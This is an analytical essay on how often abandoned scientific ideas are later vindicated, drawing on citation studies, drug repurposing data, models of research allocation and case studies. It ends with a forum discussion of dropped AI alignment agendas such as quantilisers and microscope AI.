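Stories of vindicated outsiders also leave out good ideas that were never published. Siler and colleagues could not match 189 of the rejected manuscripts to any later publication. For a smaller journal, *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* leaves 88 of 331 rejected papers untraced. Most of the missing papers were probably weak, but citation counts can't be used to judge unpublished papers.

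For *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, Paine and Fox (2018) surveyed researchers about the earlier rejections of 10,580 published ecology papers. Only 3.8 per cent of rejected papers went on to be cited more than the median article in the journal that had rejected them. But the sample included only papers that were eventually published, so it missed any good paper whose author gave up after being rejected. This survivorship bias could make the journals' decisions look better than they were.

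Some dropped ideas were sound but don't appear in stories of vindication, because nobody went back to them and found the evidence. Others can be missed because somebody reinvented them under a new name, as Rumelhart's group did with much of Werbos's method. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, writes of thousands of recorded cases in which scientists made similar discoveries independently, sometimes years apart and without knowing of the earlier one.

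In the invented example, suppose that 5 of the 990 failures had in fact returned under another name and that another 15 were sound but never revived. The share vindicated would then be 1.5 per cent instead of 1, and the share of sound ideas would be 3 per cent. Both are still far below the 31 per cent that the listener believes. For that figure to be right, 300 of the supposed failures would have to be sound, or 30 for every idea known to have been vindicated. That is a lot to assume without evidence, though nobody can rule it out by counting, because proving that a forgotten idea was sound takes research that nobody did.

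Merton gives one reason to think the hidden number is small. He suggests that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are working on the problem. If so, someone else will usually arrive at a sound idea that one group drops. But abandoned ideas may not meet the second condition. When a whole community has left a problem, few people are working on it, so the old answer is less likely to be rediscovered.

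## How often are dropped ideas vindicated?

Citation databases avoid the survivorship bias of collected stories because they list papers whether or not anyone came to value them. Researchers take the papers from some period that hardly anyone cited at first and count how many became widely cited later. These late successes, called sleeping beauties, are rare, but studies disagree about how rare. The studies also count papers, not ideas that a community took up and then dropped.

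### Counting sleeping beauties

Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, followed about 450,000 papers from the 1980 edition of the Science Citation Index. They found 60, or 1.3 per 10,000, that attracted few citations at first and many later. One of these, which explained why the material gallium nitride glows yellow, had two citations by 1992, then 20 to 30 a year from the mid-1990s. Glänzel and Garfield concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

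The 2004 article says that these papers were neglected for five years. But in the fuller study behind it, *Better Late Than Never?*, Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs found 60 by counting papers with at most one citation in their first three years. The papers then had to collect at least 50 citations by 2000, and ten times their journal's average. When they instead allowed up to two citations in the first five years, the count fell to 16.

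The figure of 1.3 per 10,000 is also a share of all papers, including those that succeeded at once. For someone with a neglected paper, the share of neglected papers that later succeed is more useful. About 40 per cent of the 1980 papers, or 180,000, had no citations in their first three years, so that share could be higher, but at most 3.3 per 10,000.

Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, introduced the term "sleeping beauties". Of about a million papers from 1988, he found 48 that averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then received more than 20 in the next four. *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (Works in Progress, 2023) gives his result as about 0.01 per cent of papers. That figure is the low end of his range for looser definitions, 100 to 1,000 papers a year out of a million.

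Because papers in some fields collect citations much faster than papers in others, *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets* (Bornmann, Ye and Ye, 2018) divided each paper's yearly citations by the average for its field. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) started from medical papers that averaged at most one citation a year for five years, and counted those that averaged at least five a year over the next five years. *On the citation lifecycle of papers with delayed recognition* (Lachance and Larivière, 2014) took papers from 1963 to 1975 that had no citations for ten years and then at least one, and found that more than half of them never received a second.

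| Study | Papers followed | Late successes | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glänzel and Garfield | About 450,000, all fields | 60 | 1.3 |
| Van Raan | About 1 million, all fields | 48 | 0.5 |
| Bornmann and colleagues | About 5.4 million, all fields | 315 | 0.6 |
| Van Raan and Winnink | About 4.3 million neglected medical papers | 5,247 | 12 |
| Lachance and Larivière | 127,284 papers first cited after ten years | 82 (more than 50 citations) | 6.4 |

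The last two rates are higher partly because they exclude papers that succeeded early. Lachance and Larivière also exclude papers that were never cited, so the true chance for a paper still uncited after ten years is lower than their figure.

### Why the counts disagree

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, objected that all such counts depend on arbitrary thresholds. They proposed a score, the beauty coefficient B, that anyone can calculate for any paper. Draw a graph of a paper's citations in each year, and a straight line from its first year to its best year. B measures how far the citations fall below the line:

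B = sum of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), from t = 0 to the best year,

where cₜ is the number of citations in year t after publication and ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year.

Suppose a paper gets no citations in its first ten years and then peaks at 20 in year 10. The line rises by 2 a year, so the gaps are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, which add up to a B of 90. With 2 citations in each of those first ten years, B would be only about 40, because the formula divides each gap by that year's citations. A paper whose citations rise by the same number every year until the peak scores 0.

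Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22,379,244 papers with at least one citation, from more than a century of research. The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces. Its citations rose sharply in 2002. Scores ranged continuously from low to very high, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties, and Ke and colleagues concluded that sleeping beauties are "far from exceptional".

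This contradicts the earlier counts less than it seems to, because a continuous distribution can still have rare extremes, as human height does. Van Raan had already described his own distribution as continuous. Works in Progress reports that the 2015 study raises his estimate at least 100-fold, but Ke and colleagues give no rate that could be compared with his. They do single out the top 1 per cent of papers, those scoring above about 33, but that share is fixed by definition and doesn't show how common delayed recognition is. Getting a count from B still requires choosing a cut-off, as *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out.

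The number of papers that count as vindicated depends heavily on the cut-offs. By a formula that van Raan fitted to his data, doubling the length of the sleep divides the number of papers by about 6.5, and doubling the number of citations after the sleep divides it by about 100. The depth of the sleep, meaning how few citations a paper gets during it, also matters. About 1 in 800 of van Raan and Winnink's medical papers woke up, but *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) counts 52 awakenings among 989,205 physics papers that had no citations for five years, or 1 in 19,000.

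Garfield's first paper on delayed recognition, from 1980, shows how much a paper's classification can depend on the definition used. According to *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025), other people cited it only 10 times by 2004, then 20 times between 2007 and 2010. It qualifies as a sleeping beauty under van Raan's definition but doesn't meet Garfield's, partly because Garfield counted self-citations and had cited the paper 16 times himself by 1990.

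Some awakenings might be luck. Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, points out that if citations arrive at random, a few papers will be cited little at first and often later without being rediscovered. Ke and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by shuffling citations among physics papers while keeping each paper's total the same. No shuffled paper scored above 30, while one real paper scored 1,722. This kind of chance can't explain the extreme cases, though it may explain some of the mild ones.

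### Papers and research programmes

The papers in all these studies are a poor reference class for a dropped research programme, such as an alignment agenda. Most of them never had a following. The studies' definitions also tend to exclude papers from programmes that did, because a paper must have few early citations to qualify. If researchers took up an idea, dropped it and later revived it, its papers would more often be cited heavily at first, then rarely, then heavily again. Van Raan says his search was not designed to detect papers with substantial early citations, so it could have missed the main papers of a revived programme.

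Converting a rate for papers into a rate for programmes also requires knowing how often papers wake together. Suppose a dropped programme produced 100 papers, each with a 1 in 800 chance of waking. If the papers wake independently, there is about a 12 per cent chance that at least one will. If they all wake together or not at all, the chance is 1 in 800, or about 0.1 per cent. Ke and colleagues found that the top sleeping beauties in physics fall into a few topics, and that papers on the same topic have very similar citation histories, which suggests that papers often wake in groups.

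Citations also don't show that an idea was right. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete. Einstein hoped that "hidden variables" would complete it and remove the instantaneous influence between distant particles that the theory seemed to require. Their paper had raised an excellent question, and its citations rose sharply from the late 1980s, even though experiments had by then gone against the kind of hidden variables he wanted.

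A paper can also look dormant while the method it describes is widely used. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis scores 3,978 and seems to wake in 2002, but according to Works in Progress, every basic statistics course was already teaching the method by then. Works in Progress makes the same point about Fisher's exact test, which scientists used throughout the twentieth century. Conversely, an idea can return without a rise in citations to its old papers, because the people who revive it cite one another.

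When long-neglected papers do become widely cited, it is often because researchers in other fields start citing them. For about 80 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Freundlich's paper became popular because it was useful for purifying water, so its popularity is little evidence of whether chemists had been wrong to neglect it.

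### Failed drugs with a second use

A better reference class would consist of projects that people worked on and then stopped. The closest example comes from the drug industry, where records show which candidates entered clinical trials and which won approval. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Limits of drug repurposing* (2018) describes a study by Arthur Neuberger, Nektarios Oraiopoulos and Donald Drakeman of 834 drug candidates that entered trials between 1980 and 2012. Of those that failed in their first use, companies tried only 16 per cent against another condition, and about 9 per cent of these succeeded. Multiplying the two gives

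0.16 × 0.09 = 0.0144,

so about 1.4 per cent of the failed drugs succeeded at a second attempt. Supporters of reusing old drugs had quoted success rates of 30 to 75 per cent, but the three researchers found no data behind those figures.

The 1.4 per cent rate counts drugs that nobody tried again as failures, so it probably understates how many could have worked. The 9 per cent rate probably overstates it, because companies presumably retried the most promising failures. The share of failed drugs that could have succeeded in a second use may therefore lie between the two, although a company with enough money could have tried some of them in many uses.

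However, most of these drugs did not succeed in the use their developers first claimed for them. Infliximab and etanercept failed against sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and later became two of the world's best-selling drugs as treatments for rheumatoid arthritis. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* gives a more extreme example. Thalidomide, which doctors gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, caused more than 10,000 birth defects and came off the market in 1961. It won approval in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, with no pregnant women in the trials. The compound proved valuable, but the belief that it was a safe treatment for morning sickness was still wrong.

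These drugs show that it is possible to track a whole set of abandoned projects, including the failures. But their rate should not be applied to scientific ideas, because a drug stays the same when a company tries it again, while researchers usually change an idea when they revive it. Nobody seems to have listed the research programmes that a field dropped in a given year and tracked what happened to each, so any base rate for dropped programmes is a guess.

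### Why people stopped

An estimate of a dropped idea's chance of vindication should depend on why people stopped working on it, so even a good base rate would be only a starting point. The drug industry provides a hint of this. In Vivo's *Deal Terminations Not The End Of The Road For Licensed Drugs* reports that when a company developing a drug loses its partner, the drug has about an even chance of staying in development, and that about 14 per cent of such drugs eventually win approval, ten times the rate for drugs that failed. The comparison is rough, because many of these drugs were never abandoned and some of the launches were in countries that the cancelled deal did not cover. But a partner can leave for business reasons, so its departure is weaker evidence against a drug than a failed trial.

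If people dropped an idea because a test went against it, the estimated chance of vindication should fall, but how far depends on what the test could have detected. When Robert Wood secretly removed Blondlot's prism, he tested whether N-rays existed, and the result left little reason to continue. Eddy Palmer looked for stomach bacteria with a stain that showed them poorly, so finding none should have lowered the estimate only slightly.

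An idea that people dropped for lack of a tool is mostly untested. Researchers once had no way to train the hidden layers of neural networks, do the calculations for Bayesian statistics, or survey the sea floor for evidence of continental drift. Some ideas dropped for this reason are wrong. When chemists could finally analyse polywater, which was thought to be a new form of water, they found impurities. A new tool is therefore a good reason to test an old idea again, but not to believe it before the results are in.

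If researchers left an idea for a more fashionable subject, the estimated chance that it is right should return to roughly what it was before they left. That chance may still have been low, since most new ideas fail. A funding cut is harder to interpret, because funders are more likely to withdraw when the results are poor. It is weaker evidence against an idea when it affected good and bad projects alike, as a law restricting a whole agency's research might.

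The reason an idea was dropped is often missing. *Computational integration and meta-analysis of abandoned cardio-(vascular/renal/metabolic) therapeutics discontinued during clinical trials* covers 92 drugs that companies gave up between 2011 and 2022. The researchers found no stated reason for 52 of them, and for 21 the stated reason was that the drug did not work well enough or was not safe. For the rest, companies commonly cited strategy. The terms used for abandoned drugs also obscure whether they failed. *Drug repurposing*, a review of the literature on these drugs, finds writers calling them "failed", "shelved" or "deprioritized", although a shelved drug may never have failed.

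### A worked update

Bayes' theorem shows how much a reason for abandonment should change an estimate. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1 per cent of dropped ideas are later vindicated, and that researchers had left 60 per cent of the vindicated ideas, but only 10 per cent of the others, because they lacked a tool. Out of 1,000 dropped ideas, 10 are vindicated and 990 are not. The missing tool applies to 6 of the 10 and to 99 of the 990. An idea that people dropped for this reason therefore has a chance of

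6 / (6 + 99) = 5.7 per cent.

An idea dropped for this reason is almost six times as likely to be vindicated, but it will still probably fail. For an idea dropped for any other reason, the estimate falls to 4/(4 + 891), or about 0.4 per cent.

The result changes a great deal when the inputs do:

| Base rate | Lacked a tool, among vindicated ideas | Lacked a tool, among the others | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
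| 1% | 60% | 10% | 5.7% |
| 1% | 60% | 30% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 60% | 10% | 24% |

The share of never-vindicated ideas that were also waiting for a tool is especially easy to get wrong, because few people study those failures. Counting the same evidence twice also distorts the estimate. Suppose an idea lacked a tool and had gone years without a clear test, and each feature is six times as common among vindicated ideas. An idea that lacks a tool will usually lack a clear test for that very reason. If the two features always occur together, the second adds no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 5.7 per cent. Multiplying the two ratios would raise the odds 36-fold and wrongly give an estimate of 27 per cent.

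### Who could supply the numbers?

Historians could estimate these shares, but knowing what became of an idea can affect how they describe why it was abandoned. Today it seems obvious that neural networks lacked a training method, but in 1970 many people would have said that Minsky and Papert had refuted them. If historians record "lacked a tool" for ideas that came back and "refuted" for similar ideas that didn't, lacking a tool will appear to predict success because they used the outcome to choose the label.

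One solution is for people who don't know the outcomes to judge why each topic was dropped. A researcher could choose a date, say 1970, and use old conference programmes and grant records to list the topics that had lost most of their researchers by then. Readers would receive only documents written before that date and record why people had left. Somebody else would then find out what became of each topic. Two readers should judge each case separately, because frequent disagreement would mean that the categories of reasons were too vague to use. Famous cases such as continental drift would have to be left out because readers would already know the outcome.

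Such a study would need a long list of dropped topics, because at a base rate of 1 per cent, 1,000 of them would yield only about 10 vindicated ones. If 6 of those 10 had lacked a tool, the true share could plausibly be from about 26 to 88 per cent, which would put the estimate in the worked example between 2.6 and 8 per cent. The share among the failures would be easier to estimate, because a random sample of a few hundred would be enough to tell whether it was nearer 10 per cent or 30.

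Publication databases can't replace the reading, because they don't record why people stopped working on something. Bornmann and colleagues compared their late-recognised papers with others on features such as the number of authors, pages and references, and concluded that the emergence of such papers seems to be unpredictable. Researchers who are leaving a topic are best placed to explain why, if they write down their reasons, and what would change their minds, before anyone knows whether they were right. Asking them twenty years later is much less reliable. Widrow, for example, dated his group's change of direction by a colleague's move to a company that did not yet exist.

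## When a small continuing effort is worth its cost

Work on a dropped idea with a 1 or 5 per cent chance of vindication will probably fail. It can still be sensible to keep someone on it if that person would contribute even less elsewhere. Musgrave, in his advice to scientific communities, doesn't say how large the minority's share should be, but philosophers have built models that can be used to calculate it.

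### How many people to put on a long shot

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) tells a story about chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. They all agree that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. Each chemist's choice is defensible, but they still haven't found the structure, because only model building would have worked and nobody tried it.

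The argument depends on diminishing returns. Kitcher supposes that a method with n people on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited staff and k sets how quickly extra people help. If two methods have ceilings p₁ and p₂ and the same k, a community of N researchers does best with this many on the first:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Some researchers should work on the weaker method whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. With 30 researchers and k = 1/10, kN is 3, so they should divide between the two unless the better method is more than about 20 times as promising as the weaker one.

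Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. In the following invented example, a community has 30 researchers and two approaches that can both succeed, independently of each other. Approach A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−n/10)) if n people work on it, and approach B with probability 0.1(1 − e^(−n/3)). B is much less promising, but a few people are enough to realise most of its potential.

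| On A | On B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 57.0% | 0% | 57.0% |
| 29 | 1 | 56.7% | 2.8% | 57.9% |
| 26 | 4 | 55.5% | 7.4% | 58.8% |
| 20 | 10 | 51.9% | 9.6% | 56.5% |
| 15 | 15 | 46.6% | 9.9% | 51.9% |

The thirtieth person on A raises A's chance of success by only 0.3 percentage points. As the first person on B, the same researcher would give B a 2.8 per cent chance. B's success matters only if A fails, which happens about 43 per cent of the time, so the move adds 1.2 points to the overall chance of success and takes away 0.3. The best split is 26 people on A and 4 on B. Putting ten people on B leaves the community worse off than putting nobody on it.

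The best split gains 1.8 points, or one extra success in about 55 such problems. If B's ceiling is below about 2.1 per cent, the gain disappears and no effort should go to B. If the smallest possible effort is one whole researcher, that threshold rises to about 2.6 per cent. An idea with a 5.7 per cent chance therefore deserves somebody's time, but one with a 1 per cent chance doesn't. The threshold falls as the field grows, from about 5 per cent with 20 researchers to about 0.3 per cent with 50, because by then the last few people on A add almost nothing.

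This assumes that the first person on B is the most useful one. Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass, whose chances rise slowly at first as people join, then quickly, then slowly again. If such a method needs ten people to reach its ceiling, one person achieves about 3 per cent of the ceiling and five achieve half. If B is like this and its ceiling is still 10 per cent, putting one, two or three people on it leaves the community slightly worse off than putting nobody on it. The best number is seven, which gives a 57.6 per cent chance overall. Before paying for a token effort, a funder should find out whether two people can achieve anything.

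### When the rivals are theories

The case for splitting is weaker when the rivals are theories that cannot both be true, but Kitcher defends splitting even then. His example is from the 1780s, when chemists were choosing between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older view that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. He imagines that the evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49 until noon one day, when an experiment reverses the figures and every rational chemist changes sides. He argues that the community would have done better to keep some chemists on each theory while the evidence was so evenly balanced.

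He then works out when splitting pays. Let the favoured theory have probability q₁ and its rival q₂, which add up to 1. If everyone works on the favourite, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community splits, it gains a smaller amount, u₂, provided that the work settles the dispute. The probability of settling it is p, the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems when enough people work on it. Splitting is better if

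p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

If p is 0.5 and u₂ is half of u₁, splitting is worthwhile when the probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent, but not when they are 65 and 35. If specialists give the rival only a 5 per cent chance, as with most dropped ideas, the gap is 0.9, and splitting is worthwhile only if the dispute is almost certain to be settled and u₂ is nearly as large as u₁.

Kitcher nevertheless thinks that geology was better off with du Toit and a few others still working on continental drift than it would have been with nobody. That seems right, but his inequality does not establish it. The inequality compares a community with everyone on one theory to a community with enough people on both to give each a fair chance, and geology with only a handful of people on drift was neither. The model of methods gives a better argument for du Toit's work, because comparing rocks in South Africa and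 South America took few resources, and one more American geologist looking for sunken land bridges would have added very little.

### Whether ambition will do the job

Most scientists choose their own projects. Kitcher suggests that a desire for fame could still spread them across different approaches. Suppose that whoever makes the discovery wins a prize, and that everyone working on the successful approach is equally likely to win it. Each person's chance of winning is then the approach's chance of success divided by the number of people working on it, so a crowded approach becomes less attractive.

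In the invented example, when all 30 people work on A, each has a 1.9 per cent chance of the prize. The first person to move to B has a 2.8 per cent chance. Others follow until 27 people are on A and 3 are on B, at which point nobody can gain by switching. The community's chance of success is then within a tenth of a percentage point of the best possible, even though none of its members was trying to improve it.

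Ambition does not draw researchers to an approach that needs a critical mass, because the first to switch would be working almost alone. Kitcher observes that a laboratory director can sometimes solve this by moving a whole group at once. But that would not work in the version of the example in which B needs ten people, because even with the best possible staffing, each person on B would have about a 1.1 per cent chance of the prize, compared with 1.9 per cent on an overcrowded A. The community would benefit from having seven people on B, but somebody would have to pay them to work on it.

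In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) uses similar reasoning to explain why scientists give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. He treats this "priority rule" as a way to allocate researchers among programmes, and argues that it works especially well when a second success adds little benefit, which is common in science because a discovery only needs to be made once.

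Several later studies question how well the rule does this. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, points out that these models require every scientist to know what every other scientist is doing. He and Ryan Muldoon also tested the models by slightly weakening two key assumptions. According to the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the models' behaviour changed so much that they could not support the claim that the priority rule ensures the best division of labour.

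Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, object that no central body assigns credit. Individual scientists credit whoever they first hear made a discovery, so credit tends to go to well-connected people. In one of their examples, John von Neumann published a proof in 1932 that seemed to rule out any theory that adds hidden variables to quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann found the flaw in 1935, but hardly anybody noticed. John Bell found it again in 1964, after David Bohm had produced a hidden-variable theory, and Bell received the credit.

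Hermann's experience is a warning to anyone thinking of working on an unfashionable idea. Few people read such work when it appears, and by the time the idea becomes popular, readers may learn of it from somebody else. Werbos had a similar experience with his method for training neural networks. The expected credit is therefore lower than the models assume, and too few people will choose such work. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science also influence how researchers are spread across projects, alongside the invisible hand of individual incentives. Dropped ideas will probably have to rely mostly on those institutions to attract researchers.

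### Giving up the better option by bad luck

A community can also lose a good option by trying it, getting unlucky results and dropping it for good. Kevin Zollman modeled this in 2010. In each round of his model, every scientist picks whichever of two methods she currently thinks is better, uses it 1,000 times and counts the successes. She then updates her opinion with Bayes' theorem, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.

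A method that nobody uses produces no evidence, so a mistaken low opinion of it can last forever. Suppose a scientist expects one method to work 75 per cent of the time and another 25 per cent. She is right about the first, but the second actually works 80 per cent of the time. If she uses only the first, her results will match her expectations, and she will never learn that the second is better.

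Zollman compared communities where everybody sees every result with rings, where each scientist sees only two neighbours' results. The rings took longer to agree but settled on the better method more often. When everybody sees the same unlucky results, they may all give up the better method at once. In a ring, some scientists never see those results and carry on with the better method, and their later results can persuade the others to return to it. Stubbornness also helps, because scientists who start with firm opinions do not all give up after a few bad results. But scientists who were both stubborn and poorly informed often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs diversity only temporarily.

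His historical example was the ulcer case, though the findings of Radomski and colleagues suggest that it does not fit the model.

The effect also depends heavily on the numbers in the model. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. In Zollman's version, one method worked 50 per cent of the time and the other 50.1 per cent. The random scatter in 1,000 trials is about 1.6 percentage points, sixteen times that difference, so a single set of results is almost no evidence about which method is better. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the better method's success rate to 51 per cent, the advantage of a ten-person ring shrank to less than two percentage points, and at 52.5 per cent it disappeared.

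Larger communities also gained little from limited communication. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected community found the better method in 99.1 per cent of runs and the ring found it in all of them, but the connected community took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977. The ring was not less accurate in any setting, so Zollman's finding holds in a weak form. It matters when there are few researchers, little data and options that are almost equally good.

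Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to recommend that scientists share less when good data are scarcest. They suggest other remedies, such as requiring more data before anyone gives up a theory, or having some researchers keep testing both options. A related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman supports the second suggestion. In that model, scientists sometimes try the method they think is worse. If they do so often enough, communities that share everything do better than rings.

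Nobody knows which real communities resemble these models, and Rosenstock and colleagues say the match is loose at best. Still, in all the models they discuss, communities need a period of diversity. That is a reason to pay a few people to keep testing an unpopular option and publish what they find. Doing so preserves diversity, as poor communication does in Zollman's models, without keeping useful results from everyone else.

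### Three efforts compared

By the early 2000s most machine learning researchers had turned away from neural networks for a second time, because other methods gave similar results with less trouble. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funds small international groups of scientists, backed a programme on neural computation led by Geoffrey Hinton. Its members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The budget was only a few hundred thousand dollars a year, because universities already paid the members' salaries, and much of it was spent on bringing them together.

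In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues showed that a network with many layers learns well if it is trained one layer at a time and then as a whole. In 2012 he and two of his students entered a neural network in an image-recognition contest and won with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Most of the field returned to neural networks within a few years.

The programme does not deserve all the credit. The winning network did not use the layer-by-layer method, and it relied on fast graphics processors and more than a million labelled photographs that the programme had not supplied. A Swiss group outside the programme had also won image contests with neural networks in 2011. The programme probably contributed most by keeping experienced people and their students in the field, so that they could use the hardware and data when these arrived.

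Support for cancer immunotherapy lasted much longer. In 1891 William Coley, a New York surgeon, began injecting cancer patients with bacteria after learning of a man whose tumour had disappeared during a severe skin infection. He later switched to killed bacteria, known as Coley's toxins. Some tumours shrank or vanished, but the preparations varied and other doctors could not get consistent results. After Coley died in 1936, most doctors relied on surgery and radiation, and later on chemotherapy.

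Coley's daughter, Helen Coley Nauts, had no medical training, but she spent decades collecting the records of patients who had received the toxins. In 1953 she helped found the Cancer Research Institute in New York with a grant of $2,000. The institute supported research on the immune system and cancer during years when most cancer specialists expected little from such research. In 2011 American regulators approved ipilimumab, which releases a natural brake on immune cells, for advanced melanoma. James Allison, whose experiments on mice in the 1990s led to the drug, shared a Nobel Prize in 2018.

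Coley was partly vindicated. He was right that provoking a reaction in the body can make a tumour shrink, and doctors now treat some bladder cancers with a weakened bacterium. But his toxins never became a standard treatment. Ipilimumab came from mainstream research on immune cells, which had plenty of other funding, so the drug would probably exist even without Nauts. Her archive mainly preserved the evidence that Coley's patients had sometimes recovered.

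Cold fusion is an abandoned idea that has not been vindicated. In March 1989, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature by passing a current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, with a palladium electrode. They reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain, but most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment found none. Later that year, a panel advising the US Department of Energy recommended against a special programme but allowed for modest support of well-designed experiments. A second review in 2004 reached much the same conclusion.

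From 2015 Google spent about $10 million on a re-test by some 30 researchers at several institutions. The researchers reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of cold fusion. They had struggled to load palladium with as much deuterium as supporters say the effect requires, so the re-test did not rule out every version of the claim. In 2023 ARPA-E, the US government's agency for risky energy research, announced about $10 million for eight further projects. In 2025 some members of the Google team reported that electrically loading palladium with deuterium raised the fusion rate by about 15 per cent when they bombarded the metal with fast deuterium ions. This result does not support the 1989 claim, because the ions drove ordinary fusion and the apparatus used vastly more energy than it released.

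| Effort | Approximate cost | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian programme on neural computation | A few hundred thousand dollars a year | 8 years, to the 2012 contest | Neural networks returned, and experienced people were ready |
| Nauts's archive and the Cancer Research Institute | $2,000 at first, much more later | 58 years, to the approval of ipilimumab | Immunotherapy became standard, but Coley's toxins did not |
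| Google's re-test of cold fusion | $10 million | About 4 years | No evidence of cold fusion, and better measuring methods |

The comparison can't show how often small efforts succeed, because two of the three are famous for having succeeded. Google's re-test cost several times as much a year as the Canadian programme and found no cold fusion, but that alone doesn't make it a bad decision. If working cold fusion were worth $1 trillion, even a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it would justify spending $10 million. This calculation is a poor guide when the chances are so small, because nobody can tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million, and a large enough prize would justify testing almost anything. A better reason for the re-test was that it could answer a definite question within a fixed budget.

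### What to keep

The right form for a small effort depends on why people stopped. If they left because of fashion or a funding cut, useful work remains, and a few salaried people can do it. They preserve skills that papers don't record, such as how to get an unreliable experiment to work, and they can train students. The Canadian programme did this. The risk is that people who spend their careers on an idea become its advocates and stop looking for evidence against it. They may also achieve nothing if the work needs a larger group.

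An archive is much cheaper than continued research. It should contain the data, including failed attempts, and the reasons people gave at the time for stopping. This keeps the work from being forgotten and makes it harder for later histories to blame the whole decline on a single culprit. Nauts had to assemble her collection later from scattered hospital records, which took far more work than keeping them together would have. But people cannot learn a craft from an archive, and an archive is useless if nobody knows it exists.

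Scheduled re-tests suit an idea that people dropped because of a negative result, since that result may stop being good evidence as methods improve. If somebody had agreed in 1954 to repeat Palmer's search for stomach bacteria every ten years with the best stain available, a pathologist might have found them in 1964. Scientists are unlikely to volunteer for this. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule systematically discourages repeating other people's experiments, because the credit goes to whoever was first. A funder would therefore have to commission the re-test, and it would help if supporters and critics agreed beforehand on what counts as a fair one. Otherwise, supporters can blame a negative result on the test conditions, as cold fusion's supporters did when they said the palladium did not contain enough deuterium.

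When an idea lacks a tool, people can do little until the tool arrives, so it makes more sense to write down the conditions for restarting than to keep a small effort going. Someone leaving neural network research in 1969 could have written that the subject would deserve another look when computing cost a hundredth as much. At the rate Sejnowski later estimated, a tenfold fall every five years, that would have happened by 1979. Writing down the conditions takes almost no effort, and it helps people notice when the obstacle has gone and resist calls for a revival after every minor advance. But someone must be responsible for checking the conditions, say every five years, or the document will be forgotten along with the idea.

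A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why the cheap forms should usually come first. Two researchers at $200,000 a year each cost $8 million over 20 years. Suppose their work would bring a vindicated idea back five years sooner. If the idea has a 1 per cent chance of vindication, the expected gain is 0.05 of a year, so a year's earlier return must be worth at least $160 million to cover the cost. If the chance is 5.7 per cent, about $28 million is enough. An archive at $5,000 a year costs $100,000 over the same period. If it brought the idea back only one year sooner, then at a 1 per cent chance that year would need to be worth $10 million to cover the archive's cost.

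## Which alignment agendas were dropped, and what became of them

Nobody keeps an official list of the agendas that alignment researchers have abandoned, but some of them tried to draw one up in an online forum discussion. One participant asked which ideas the field had more or less given up, and offered six candidates:

- Impact measures penalise a system for changing its surroundings more than its task requires.
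- Quantilisers pick at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best one.
- In market making, one model predicts what a person will finally conclude, and a second model earns rewards for shifting that prediction by showing the person new information.
- STEM AI would work only on science and engineering, so that it learned as little as possible about people.
- Microscope AI would never act. Researchers would examine the inside of a trained network to learn what it had discovered.
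- Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning trains a system to help a person whose goals it has to work out.

The participant added that the list showed which ideas were neglected, not whether they deserved to be. Only one person explicitly agreed, and only about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which they still thought was basically right. Another reply said that market making was no worse off than other ways of supervising very capable systems, since none is easy to get working. Two people defended microscope AI. One expected developers to turn to it once their next training run looked dangerous. The other thought it was already happening, because language models write code and formal proofs that people can inspect. That seems a stretch, since microscope AI would mean inspecting the network instead of running it, and a model has to run to write a proof.

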